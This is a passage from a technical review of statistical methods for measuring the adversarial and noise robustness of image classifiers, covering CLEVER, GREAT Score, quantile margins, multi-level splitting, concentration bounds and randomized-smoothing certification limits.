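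CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite L, so Goodfellow replaces the staircase's jumps with very steep ramps. CLEVER's 512,000 sample points on CIFAR-10 contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up one part in a trillion of each step, there is a 99.8% chance that none of those values falls on a ramp. This is why no number of random samples can bound L without further assumptions. Sampling can show that steep regions are rare, but a single one near the image is enough to make the bound wrong.

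Goodfellow adds that computer rounding can accidentally have similar effects, and that CLEVER's output does not show when this happens. Gradient masking exposes the same weakness in attacks.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works and can therefore skip the staircase when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two defences that mask gradients: reducing colours to 3 bits and JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with fewer colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the defences didn't inflate the score. They add that CLEVER uses the network's raw class scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients.

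This reply answers the objection only for known masking. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it, and his concern was masking that nobody has noticed. The corrected score also describes the network without its rounding step, while the system in use includes that step. When colours have only 3 bits, raising a pixel by 1/255 can push it over a threshold and change the rounded value by 32/255. A small change can therefore affect the full system much more than the network alone, so the score is not a proven lower bound for the full system, even if L is exact. CLEVER seems useful as a hint that a stronger attack may exist, which is one of the uses its developers suggest, but not as a safety guarantee.

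### GREAT Score: a bounded margin on generated images

Li and colleagues avoid estimating slopes. Their GREAT Score uses images from a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into new images of a requested class. For each image, they take the classifier's probability for the correct class and subtract its highest probability for any wrong class. They replace negative results with zero, multiply by √(π/2), and average over all images. This takes one pass through the classifier per image. For the largest networks they tested, the method took about 0.04 seconds per image, compared with a minute for AutoAttack. The score also works on commercial systems that return only output probabilities, such as face recognition services.

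As an estimator, this average is well behaved, because each image contributes between 0 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Li and colleagues prove that the average is within ε of its expectation with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of images is at least

n = 32e·ln(2/δ) / ε².

Here ε is the half-width, not a perturbation budget. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 128,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality for the same bounded score requires only

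n = (π/2)·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

which is about 1,160 images, or 111 times fewer. Li and colleagues use a general inequality for functions of independent variables, whose large constants are unnecessary for a plain average. Their proof also leaves out the factor √(π/2), but the bound is so loose that the theorem is still true.

The difference matters in practice because, with the 500 images they use, their theorem gives a 95% half-width of 0.80, larger than any of the 17 uncalibrated CIFAR-10 scores they report (0.112 to 0.583). Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.076, which is narrow enough to separate the highest and lowest scores but not most neighbouring ones.

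Li and colleagues also claim that the expected score is a certified lower bound on the mean radius over the generated images, but their proof appears to have a gap. It uses a theorem that if a function lies between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise changes by at most √(2/π) per unit shift in the noise. In GREAT Score, the Gaussian noise is the generator's input, so the theorem limits how fast the average margin changes as that input shifts. The proof applies the same limit to changes in the generated image, which doesn't follow.

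A small example shows that the claim can fail. Suppose images have one pixel, the generator always produces 0.51 for class A and 0.49 for class B, and the classifier's log-odds for A are 1,000·(x − 0.5). The classifier assigns the correct class a probability above 99.99% on every image, so its GREAT Score is 1.25, even though each image is only 0.01 from the boundary.

The underlying problem is that the GREAT Score is computed from confidence, which is not the same as distance to the decision boundary. Rescaling the class scores by a constant, as described earlier, changes no radius. But if the constant is large and the scores are then converted to probabilities with softmax, the GREAT Score moves towards 1.25 times the accuracy. An undefended network with an average margin of 0.8 would score 1.0. By comparison, the CW attack fooled one of Weng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks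 at an average L2 distance of 0.195.

Li and colleagues checked their scores against the CW attack, and the attack distances were always larger, as the claim requires. This is weak evidence because the average attack distances for the 17 networks were between 1.08 and 1.94 and the score cannot exceed 1.25, so the check had little chance of failing. A better test would include accurate, confident networks with no defence.

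The calibration step shows how much the score depends on the output layer. It rescales the outputs so that the ranking of networks agrees as closely as possible with the ranking by CW distance. This raised one network's score from 0.112 to 0.909 without changing its decisions. The score's rank correlation with the public leaderboard was 0.90 with the best of four output layers and −0.50 with another, a rescaled softmax.

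The generator adds a further error, because Li and colleagues' guarantee covers the images it produces, not photographs. Of the 17 networks, 15 had GREAT Scores 8% to 29% lower on 500 real CIFAR-10 test images than on generated ones, and the other two had the same scores on both. All 17 were also 5 to 14 points more accurate under AutoAttack on generated images than on the leaderboard's real ones, so the generated images seem easier. Li and colleagues recognise that the method relies on a good generator and on images that belong to the requested class.

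### Quantiles of the radii

A quantile of the radii is still a distance, but it avoids the drawbacks of the mean and the minimum. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the radius that all but a small share σ of correctly classified inputs reach, and suggest σ = 5% as a common choice. This metric fixes the share of inputs and reports a distance, the reverse of robust accuracy.

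The confidence interval for a quantile requires no assumption about the distribution of radii. Each sampled radius falls below the true 5% quantile with probability 5%, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution. With 200 radii, this number is between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. In those cases, the true quantile is between the 5th and 17th smallest radii in the sample. The interval doesn't depend on the values of the largest radii, so some of them can be infinite.

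This interval fails on small samples. With 20 radii, the formula of Kielhöfer and colleagues gives the range from the smallest radius to the fourth smallest, which contains the true quantile only 63% of the time, mainly because all 20 radii are above the true quantile in 36% of samples. The smallest radius can serve as the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval only if there are at least 72 radii. This probably explains why Kielhöfer and colleagues found the method unreliable with fewer than 20.

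Their alternative assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed. They tested both methods on three MNIST networks, using exact verification software to find the radii to within a small step. Reliably determining which of two networks had the larger margin took at least 200 radii with the distribution-free method and about 100 with the log-normal method. The smaller sample saves considerable time because exact verification is slow.

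It is less clear whether the assumption is safe. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, had concluded that it was too strong. He used a different estimator, a Bayesian one, with about 30 images and found that the results agreed with a reference value from about 1,000 images only around 80% of the time. The later paper calls its log-normal method accurate, but its test was whether the overall spread of 1,000 intervals overlapped the reference value, and the method could pass even if half the intervals missed that value. Until someone measures the coverage directly on more networks, the distribution-free interval is safer.

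The robustness margin also leaves out misclassified inputs. If it counted their radii as zero, the 5% quantile would be zero for any network with an error rate above 5%, such as the leaderboard network with 92.23% accuracy. Excluding them avoids this, but a network's margin could then increase if it misclassified inputs close to the boundary. The margin should therefore appear next to accuracy. For example, a network with 90% accuracy and σ = 5% is correct and robust up to the margin on 85.5% of all inputs.

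Quantiles can also be bounded when the radii are known only approximately. Replacing each radius with a proven lower bound never raises a quantile, and replacing it with an attack distance never lowers one. An evaluator can therefore take the lower end of the interval from certificates and the upper end from attacks, as with robust accuracy.

An evaluator can report the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of choosing one quantile. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error on the curve, and the resulting confidence band has the same half-width as Hoeffding's interval for a single ε. With exact radii for 10,000 images, the whole curve is within 1.36 percentage points of the population curve with 95% confidence.

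## How is the chance of failure under random noise estimated?

If the threat is a noisy camera sensor instead of an attacker, the probability that noise produces a wrong label is more useful than the distance to the nearest mistake. That distance does not measure how common mistakes are, because an image can have the same radius of robustness whether one direction leads to a mistake at that distance or a thousand do. For one image, the failure probability is e = 1 − q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label under the chosen noise.

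### Plain sampling

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, adds each of n independent noise draws to the image separately and reports the share of wrong answers. This share is an unbiased estimate of e, and all the bounds for accuracy apply, with noise draws in place of test images. Independence is a safer assumption here than it is for test images, because a computer generates the noise. A Hoeffding half-width of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 draws.

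Many applications need far more precision than that. A camera system that classifies 30 images a second processes 2.6 million a day, so even a failure rate of one in a million would mean two or three failures daily. To show with 95% confidence that e is below one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(20)/(2·10⁻¹²), or about 1.5 trillion draws, even if none fails. The exact binomial calculation requires about 3 million draws without a failure, which is the n at which (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ falls to 5%.

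This difference can determine whether a test is feasible. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million draws on an image network with 2 million parameters. At that speed, the exact method would take 36 minutes per image and Hoeffding's would take 34 years.

Even under the exact test, a classifier's failure rate must be far below the threshold for it to pass reliably. If the threshold is one in a million and the true failure rate is half that, 3 million draws produce no failures only 22% of the time. If the true rate is a tenth of the threshold, the classifier passes 74% of the time.

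Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend an exact binomial test to decide whether an image's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. They criticise an earlier method that compares the share of failures in 100 draws directly with the tolerance. The criticism is fair, because even when none of the 100 draws fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3%.

Measuring a small failure rate e takes more draws than bounding it. With n draws, the standard deviation of the estimate, relative to e, is about 1/√(ne), so a relative error of 10% requires 100/e draws. This is 100 million draws for a rate of one in a million, and 100 trillion for one in a trillion.

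### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues avoid most of this computation with adaptive multi-level splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a quantity s that measures how close the classifier is to a mistake. For an image, s is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the classifier fails when s is zero or more.

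Suppose we choose increasing levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with L_K = 0. A noisy image can reach zero only if it also reaches every lower level, so

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If the levels are close together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute s for each.
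2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the copies reach, or at zero if that score is positive. Multiply the running estimate by the share of copies at or above the level.
3. Discard the copies below the level and refill the set to N by drawing survivors at random, with repetition.
4. Move each copy at random M times, then return to step 2 unless the level is already zero.

For example, suppose each of the first five rounds keeps 10% of the copies, and in the sixth round 37% score zero or more. The estimate is then 0.1⁵ × 0.37, or 3.7 in a million.

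Step 4 is necessary because refilling the set creates about ten copies of each survivor. It moves these copies with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution by taking random steps. With uniform noise, each move proposes a small random step, which the copy takes only if the new point is within the noise region and at or above the current level. After enough moves, the copies spread out over the region above the level.

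If no failures exist, the level never reaches zero and the basic algorithm never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a threshold, P_min, and report a failure probability of zero. In one experiment P_min was exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Reaching it takes 109 rounds if each round keeps a tenth of the copies.

Splitting saves little when the failure rate is one in a million, but it makes much rarer failures measurable. If the copies at each level were independent, then with N = 10,000 each factor would have a relative standard deviation of 3%. A failure rate of one in a million involves about six factors, so their combined relative error would be about 7%. For one in a trillion it would be about 10%. With M = 1,000, the one-in-a-million estimate takes about 60 million classifications, while plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same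 precision. The one-in-a-trillion estimate takes about 120 million, while plain sampling would need about 93 trillion.

### Tests of splitting

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so formal verification software had already determined which of 500 stated properties it could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that the network could violate, and correctly reported a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172, so the failure rates for those 8 are probably below about 3 in 10 billion. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

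The next tests used image networks with uniform noise in an L∞ ball. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates closely matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input values as MNIST and needed more random moves for comparable accuracy. For the network with 2 million parameters, tested on CIFAR-100, a splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and again agreed with plain sampling.

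The method's settings can bias its estimates. Keeping half or a quarter of the copies at each level, instead of a tenth, did so for rarer failures, but changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference on the collision network. These checks compare splitting with plain sampling, so they cover only failures common enough for plain sampling to measure, which on the collision network meant failure rates above about 3 in 10 million. For much rarer failures, where evaluators need the method most, nobody has an independent figure to compare with.

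### The guarantee that splitting gives up

Plain sampling gives exact confidence limits because its draws are independent, but splitting does not, since the copies in later rounds descend from the same few survivors. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that adaptive splitting is unbiased if s has a continuous distribution and the copies at each level are perfect random samples from the region above that level. With a finite number of moves, the copies only approximate such samples.

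A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the algorithm has found an input that the classifier gets wrong, but an estimate of zero does not rule them out. Suppose failures fill one millionth of the noise region, and the classifier is very confident everywhere around them. The 10,000 starting copies miss the failures in 99% of runs, and later rounds move the copies towards places where the classifier is less confident, and so away from the failures. There is a 74% chance that thirty repeated runs would all miss them, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy. Three million plain random draws would find a failure with 95% probability.

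Attacks have the same weakness. Like accuracy under attack, the share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper bound on the share that are truly robust. Webb and colleagues say that lowering P_min makes this bound arbitrarily tighter, but this holds only if the search finds the failures. They acknowledge that the method may not suit situations with an effective adversary, because harmful inputs can have a probability below P_min, or even exactly zero.

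### Importance sampling and later estimators

Importance sampling draws noise from a distribution that causes more failures than the real noise does, then corrects for the change. If p is the density of the real noise and g is the density used for sampling, each failure counts as p/g instead of 1. The estimate is unbiased if g can produce every failure that p can.

The variance of the importance sampling estimate depends heavily on g, the density from which the noise is drawn. Suppose the original noise is Gaussian, the classifier is linear and the failure rate is one in a million. Centring the noise on the nearest misclassified point then gives a relative error of 10% with about 540 draws, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. However, if a second failure region lies in the opposite direction, these draws will almost never reach it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

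Evaluators who do not know where the failures are might instead widen the noise in every direction. If they increase the noise's standard deviation by 10% for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the average squared weight is about 10²⁰, so a few draws dominate the estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of input values.

More recent estimators use information from inside the network. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, more efficient estimators of this kind appeared in 2023, and others extended the approach to colour shifts and geometric changes. Webb and colleagues had suggested using gradients to guide the random moves in splitting. This should make splitting more efficient, but it can send the search in the wrong direction when a network masks its gradients.

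### Averaging over inputs

An estimate of probabilistic robustness from n images with m noise draws each has the variance given at the start, V/n + W/(nm), which comes from two sources of randomness. For a given image, the average of m draws has variance q(1 − q)/m. The mean of this variance over images is W/m, where W is the mean of q(1 − q). The images also differ in q, which adds V, the variance of q across images. One image's average therefore has total variance V + W/m, and averaging n independent images divides this by n.

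If every classification takes the same compute, extra images are always at least as useful as extra draws. Doubling n halves both terms of the variance, while doubling m halves only W/(nm). For a fixed total of N = nm classifications, the variance is (mV + W)/N, which is smallest when m = 1. In the earlier example, where 20% of images fail half the time and the rest never do, V is 0.04 and W is 0.05. Testing 10,000 images with one draw each gives a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 100 images with 100 draws each.

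More draws per image make sense if new images are expensive. If collecting and labelling an image uses as much of the budget as c noise draws, the best number of draws per image is √(cW/V). With c = 1,000 in the same example, this is about 35. A budget equivalent to a million draws then covers 966 images and gives a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 0.95 for one draw per image and 0.90 for 1,000.

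If the set of images is fixed, the V/n term disappears and extra noise draws reduce all the remaining error. Published error bars often measure only this remaining error. Wang and colleagues report a robustness of 74.53% for one CIFAR-10 network, with a standard deviation of 0.027 percentage points over ten runs. They measured it on the 9,228 test images that the network classified correctly. Sampling new images could add a standard deviation of up to 0.45 percentage points.

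The number of images also limits what an evaluator can show about rare failures. Splitting might find that noise causes errors less than once in a trillion draws on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The 95% upper limit on the average failure rate would still be 0.03%, because images that always fail could make up 0.03% of the population. A few fragile images can account for most of the average, so measuring e very precisely on the others adds little.

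Mu and Lim call probabilistic robustness with uniform noise "tower robustness". The name comes from the tower law, by which averaging within groups and then across groups gives the overall average. They note that a finite sample estimates tower robustness without bias, but propose separate upper and lower bounds to control the variance. For the lower bound, they test each image for a failure rate below κ at significance level α, and let P be the share of images that pass. The lower bound is (1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α).

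This bound is valid but unnecessarily loose. With Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both κ and α, it can't exceed 74%, even if the classifier never fails. Smaller values raise this limit but require more draws. P is also an estimate from a finite set of images, so it needs its own margin of error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the per-image averages, as for the corrupted images earlier, is simpler and doesn't need κ. Mu and Lim claim as an advantage that their bound can include images with a proof of robustness, but the plain average can include them too, counting each as q = 1.

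### Choosing the noise distribution

All these estimates assume that the evaluator knows the noise distribution. This is sometimes true by design. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng, 2025) studies users who protect their privacy by adding noise of a known type to their data before sending it to a classifier. If the classifier's answer stays correct for every change up to some size, the probability that the noise stays within that size is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer.

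This bound needs no noise samples, but it can be very loose for inputs with many values. If each of 3,072 colour values stays within the limit 99.9% of the time, all of them do so at once only 4.6% of the time, but the classifier might still be right on nearly every draw. Zheng finds that the theory matches experiments most closely for inputs with few dimensions.

When the noise distribution is unknown, Wang and colleagues propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness, the metric described at the start. For each labelled image, they take the lowest robustness over the admissible noise distributions, then average these minimums over the data distribution.

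To estimate it, they train a small network to produce noise that causes as many errors as possible. The noise comes from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which they enlarge to the size of the image and constrain to the budget. After training, they freeze the noise generator and measure how often the classifier is right on noisy test images. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network classified correctly without noise.

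| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |

The choice of noise affects the networks' ranking as well as their scores. ResNet18 is the most robust of the four under uniform noise but only third under learned noise. Almost every image has some harmful perturbation within the budget, so the networks have nearly identical worst-case accuracy.

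The estimates can be far above the minimum they are meant to estimate, although Wang and colleagues describe the metric as conservative. A learned distribution gives an upper bound on the minimum, because another admissible distribution may cause more errors. This is the same problem as the attack gap, except that the search is over distributions instead of perturbations.

Wang and colleagues' own results show that the gap is large. For ResNet18 at 16/255, the classifier's accuracy was 73.25% with trained noise that was the same for every image, 64.88% with noise that depended on the label, and 84.17% with noise that depended on the image. Noise that may vary with the image can do at least as much harm as noise that can't, since a generator can produce noise that doesn't depend on the image. The 84.17% is therefore at least 10.9 points above the minimum for image-dependent noise. The 76.29%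 in the table comes from noise that depends on both the image and the label, so comparing it with the 64.88% for label-dependent noise shows that it is at least 11.4 points too high. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values.

The ResNet50 score has a similar problem, since it fell from 86.81% to 80.12% when the noise generator was trained with features from the smaller ResNet18. When all four networks are tested on noise from generators trained with ResNet18's features, ResNet50 still ranks first, but its lead over ResNet18 falls from 10.6 to 3.9 points. An evaluator should try several generators and report the lowest result, as with attacks.

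Even with a better search, the choice of which distributions to include in the admissible set would remain open. Unless these distributions have a minimum spread, a sufficiently flexible generator can imitate an attack, and the metric approaches robust accuracy. The reported value then depends mainly on how flexible the generator is and how well it was trained. For ResNet18, increasing the number of Gaussian components from 7 to 12 lowered the score from 76.27% to 73.11%.

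It seems better to base the set on what engineers know about the equipment. If they know a sensor's noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation in a certain range, an evaluator could test ten noise levels across that range and report the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 images, dividing the permitted error probability among ten levels increases Hoeffding's half-width only from 1.36 to 1.73 percentage points.

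### Low failure rates and nearby mistakes

Accuracy is 97% under uniform noise and 0% under AutoAttack, although both stay within the same budget. The bound for two-class linear classifiers mentioned earlier shows how such gaps can arise. Giraudon and colleagues derive it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the coordinates of the noise. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly because β·x + β₀ is positive, so that r = (β·x + β₀)/‖β‖.

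Let the noise be εZ, where the coordinates Z₁, …, Z_d are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The classifier fails if the noise lowers its score by more than r‖β‖. Since the noise is symmetric, this has the same probability as

β₁Z₁ + … + β_d Z_d > r‖β‖/ε.

Each term β_i Z_i has mean zero and a range of width 2|β_i|. The sum of the squared ranges is therefore 4‖β‖², and Hoeffding's inequality gives

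P(failure) ≤ exp( −2(r‖β‖/ε)² / (4‖β‖²) ) = exp( −r²/(2ε²) ).

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates d, although the noise gets longer as d grows. The square of each noise coordinate εZ_i has mean ε²/3, so the typical L2 length of the noise is ε√(d/3). For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this is 32ε. The failure rate is at most one in 1,000 when r, the length of the smallest harmful perturbation, is 3.7ε, even though the noise is then about 8.6 times as long as that perturbation.

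In high dimensions, random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary, so little of the noise's length moves the image towards it. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of failure. If the weights are of similar size, the weighted sum of the noise is approximately normal, and the classifier still fails only once in 1,000 draws when the noise is about 18 times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation.

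An attacker with the same L∞ budget can change every colour value in the most harmful direction. With equal weights, this moves the score as far as an L2 step of 55ε straight towards the boundary. The attacker therefore succeeds on every image with r below 55ε, including images on which random noise almost never causes an error. If r is 3.7ε, the attacker needs only a fifteenth of the budget.

A measured failure rate can provide an upper limit on a linear classifier's radius. If noise causes errors with probability α, rearranging the bound gives

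r ≤ ε√(2·ln(1/α)).

A failure rate of one in a million implies that the nearest mistake is within 5.3ε of the input, much closer than the typical noise length of 32ε. But a low failure rate under noise gives no useful lower limit on that distance.

For neural networks with curved boundaries, even the upper bound on the failure rate can be wrong. Suppose a classifier is right only within 10ε of an image. The formula puts its failure rate below exp(−50), but nearly every noise draw is about 32ε long and causes an error.

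### Concentration as a limit on robustness

The bound above uses the concentration of noise around one fixed image. Concentration can also describe how the inputs are distributed, with almost the opposite implication. A distribution is concentrated in this sense if every region containing a substantial share of the inputs is close to nearly all the other inputs. If a classifier has a noticeable error rate on such a distribution, most inputs are close to one it misclassifies.

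Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region containing at least half of all inputs. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove for any concentrated distribution that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), an attacker with budget b can make the classifier err on more than half of all inputs.

To prove this, let S be the set of inputs farther than b from every error, and suppose S contains at least half of all inputs. Then at most a share α(b) of inputs lies farther than b from S. The error rate is larger than α(b), so at least one error must be within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S. So S contains less than half of all inputs. With a further budget of b₂, the attacker can move all but a share α(b₂) of inputs to an error.

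For inputs with d independent coordinates, the paper cites a bound on the share of inputs that need more than b changed coordinates to reach an error. This share is at most exp(−b²/d) divided by the error rate. With 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing at most 169 coordinates would be enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. This calculation does not apply to CIFAR-10, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related.

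In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested empirically whether real images are concentrated. They searched MNIST and CIFAR-10 for regions that contain a required share of images but are close to as few others as possible. If a classifier's errors formed such a region, an attacker could produce errors only from images inside it and the few nearby. For L∞ budgets, they placed boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For L2 budgets, they used a union of balls.

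They also had to account for selection bias, because a region chosen to be far from the training images tends to look more isolated than it is. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an attacker could reach one set of regions from an average of 13.7% of training images but 18.1% of test images. They therefore based their conclusions on the test images. The table compares such regions with the robustly trained networks of the time.

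| Dataset and budget | Images in the region | Images within reach of it | Trained network's failures under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The networks' ordinary error rates were slightly lower than the shares in the second column. On MNIST with the L∞ budget, the network was close to the estimated limit. In the other two rows, concentration explains much less than the observed failure rate, and Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't the only reason for vulnerability.

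The search may have missed better regions, so the figures in the third column are upper estimates of the failures that concentration makes unavoidable, and a better search would widen the gap. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for regions bounded by a single flat surface and found much tighter limits. They regard this as further evidence that concentration does not explain why the best classifiers are vulnerable.

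Both results concern what is possible. A suitable error region may exist even if no one knows how to train a classifier whose errors fall inside it. Still, the results suggest that there was room for improvement, and some improvement followed. The leading CIFAR-10 network of 2021 failed on 33.4% of images under attack at the same L∞ budget, down from 52.96%. Its ordinary error rate was 7.8%. The region in the table's last row is large enough to contain that many errors, so the failure rate forced by concentration alone is at most about 29%.

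## How does sampling error limit a certified radius?

A classifier with a low failure rate under random noise can still make mistakes near an input. Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee by changing the classifier. It runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change that label. The distance depends on the probability of each label under noise, which an evaluator can only estimate by sampling.

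### From a vote to a radius

Let f be the network, known as the base classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when noise is added to x. Suppose that label is A, and that f returns it with probability p > 1/2. Then g returns A everywhere within an L2 distance of

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

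where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

To prove this, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ, which also moves the centre of the noise. We need to find the classifier that returns A least often around x + δ, among all those that return A with probability p around x. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about optimal statistical tests, implies that this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning A falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p returns A at least as often around x + δ, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

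We cannot certify a larger radius from p alone, because f might be that linear classifier. For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g returns the same class for every input, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

### Two rounds of sampling

The standard certification procedure replaces p with a lower confidence limit:

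1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p, with error probability α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return A and the radius that the formula gives for the limit. Otherwise, abstain.

The second round uses new copies because the winning label's share of the first vote probably overstates its true probability. If the first round picks the wrong label, the procedure almost always abstains after the second. With 100,000 votes in the second round, it abstains when the label picked in the first round gets less than about 50.5% of them.

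For most images, sampling error reduces the radius only slightly. If A gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 1.26σ, compared with 1.28σ if p were known to be exactly 0.9. The loss is much greater when p is close to 1.

### The cap on the radius

If all n votes are for A, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is α^(1/n), the value of p at which a unanimous vote has probability α. With the standard settings, this limit is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. No image can be certified at a larger radius with these settings, even if f returns A for every input and the true radius is infinite.

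Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower cap on the radius. It subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the share of votes, so a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9941, which limits the certified radius to 2.52σ. The table gives the caps for other sample sizes at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Cap with Clopper-Pearson | Cap with Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.89σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.57σ |
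| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.08σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.52σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.90σ |

The two limits on p differ by only 0.6 percentage points at n = 100,000, but Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1 that this difference reduces the radius by a third. Reaching a radius of 3.81σ with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 724 million copies.

Even the Clopper-Pearson cap grows very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues state that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives 218,000. A radius of 5σ needs 24 million, which would take about an hour per CIFAR-10 image at their reported speed of 15 seconds for the standard procedure. Multi-level splitting could estimate much smaller failure probabilities, but they did not use it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

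The cap is visible in their CIFAR-10 results. The last four columns show the percentage of test images that the procedure labelled correctly and certified at each L2 radius. The caps are calculated from σ.

| σ | Clopper-Pearson cap | Hoeffding cap | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 77 | 42 | 25 | 0 |
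| 0.50 | 1.91 | 1.26 | 66 | 43 | 32 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 2.52 | 47 | 34 | 28 | 14 |

Every zero in the table is at a radius above the Clopper-Pearson cap, so the zeros result from the noise level and the number of samples, and don't show that the classifiers fail at those distances. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead would also reduce the 25% at σ = 0.25 and the 8% at σ = 0.50 to zero, even with the same networks and votes. On ImageNet, a certified accuracy of 29% at σ = 0.50 and radius 1.5 would fall to zero too. More noise raises the cap, but it also makes images harder to recognise, as the column for radius 0 shows.

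### A randomised limit

The Clopper-Pearson limit is still slightly too cautious. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) explains that n votes can produce only n + 1 different counts, and so only n + 1 limits. The probability that the limit is wrong can equal α only at a few values of p. It is lower at all others, and zero when p is above α^(1/n).

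Voráček removes this slack with a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each image. When calculating the lower limit on p, he multiplies the probability of the observed number of votes by W. For a unanimous vote, this changes the limit from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). The error probability is then exactly α for every p, and he proves that no other valid limit excludes values below the true p more often.

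With the standard settings, the median radius after a unanimous vote rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. In one unanimous vote in a thousand, W is below α, so the limit is 1 and the certified radius is infinite. This is within the permitted error rate, but a single such image makes the mean certified radius infinite. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws W once per image, rather than redrawing it until the radius is large.

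### Stopping early

Evaluators can save more computation by using fewer than 100,000 copies for some images. Often they only need to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius, which means deciding whether p is above or below a threshold. If the true p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 votes give the wrong answer with probability at most about two in a billion.

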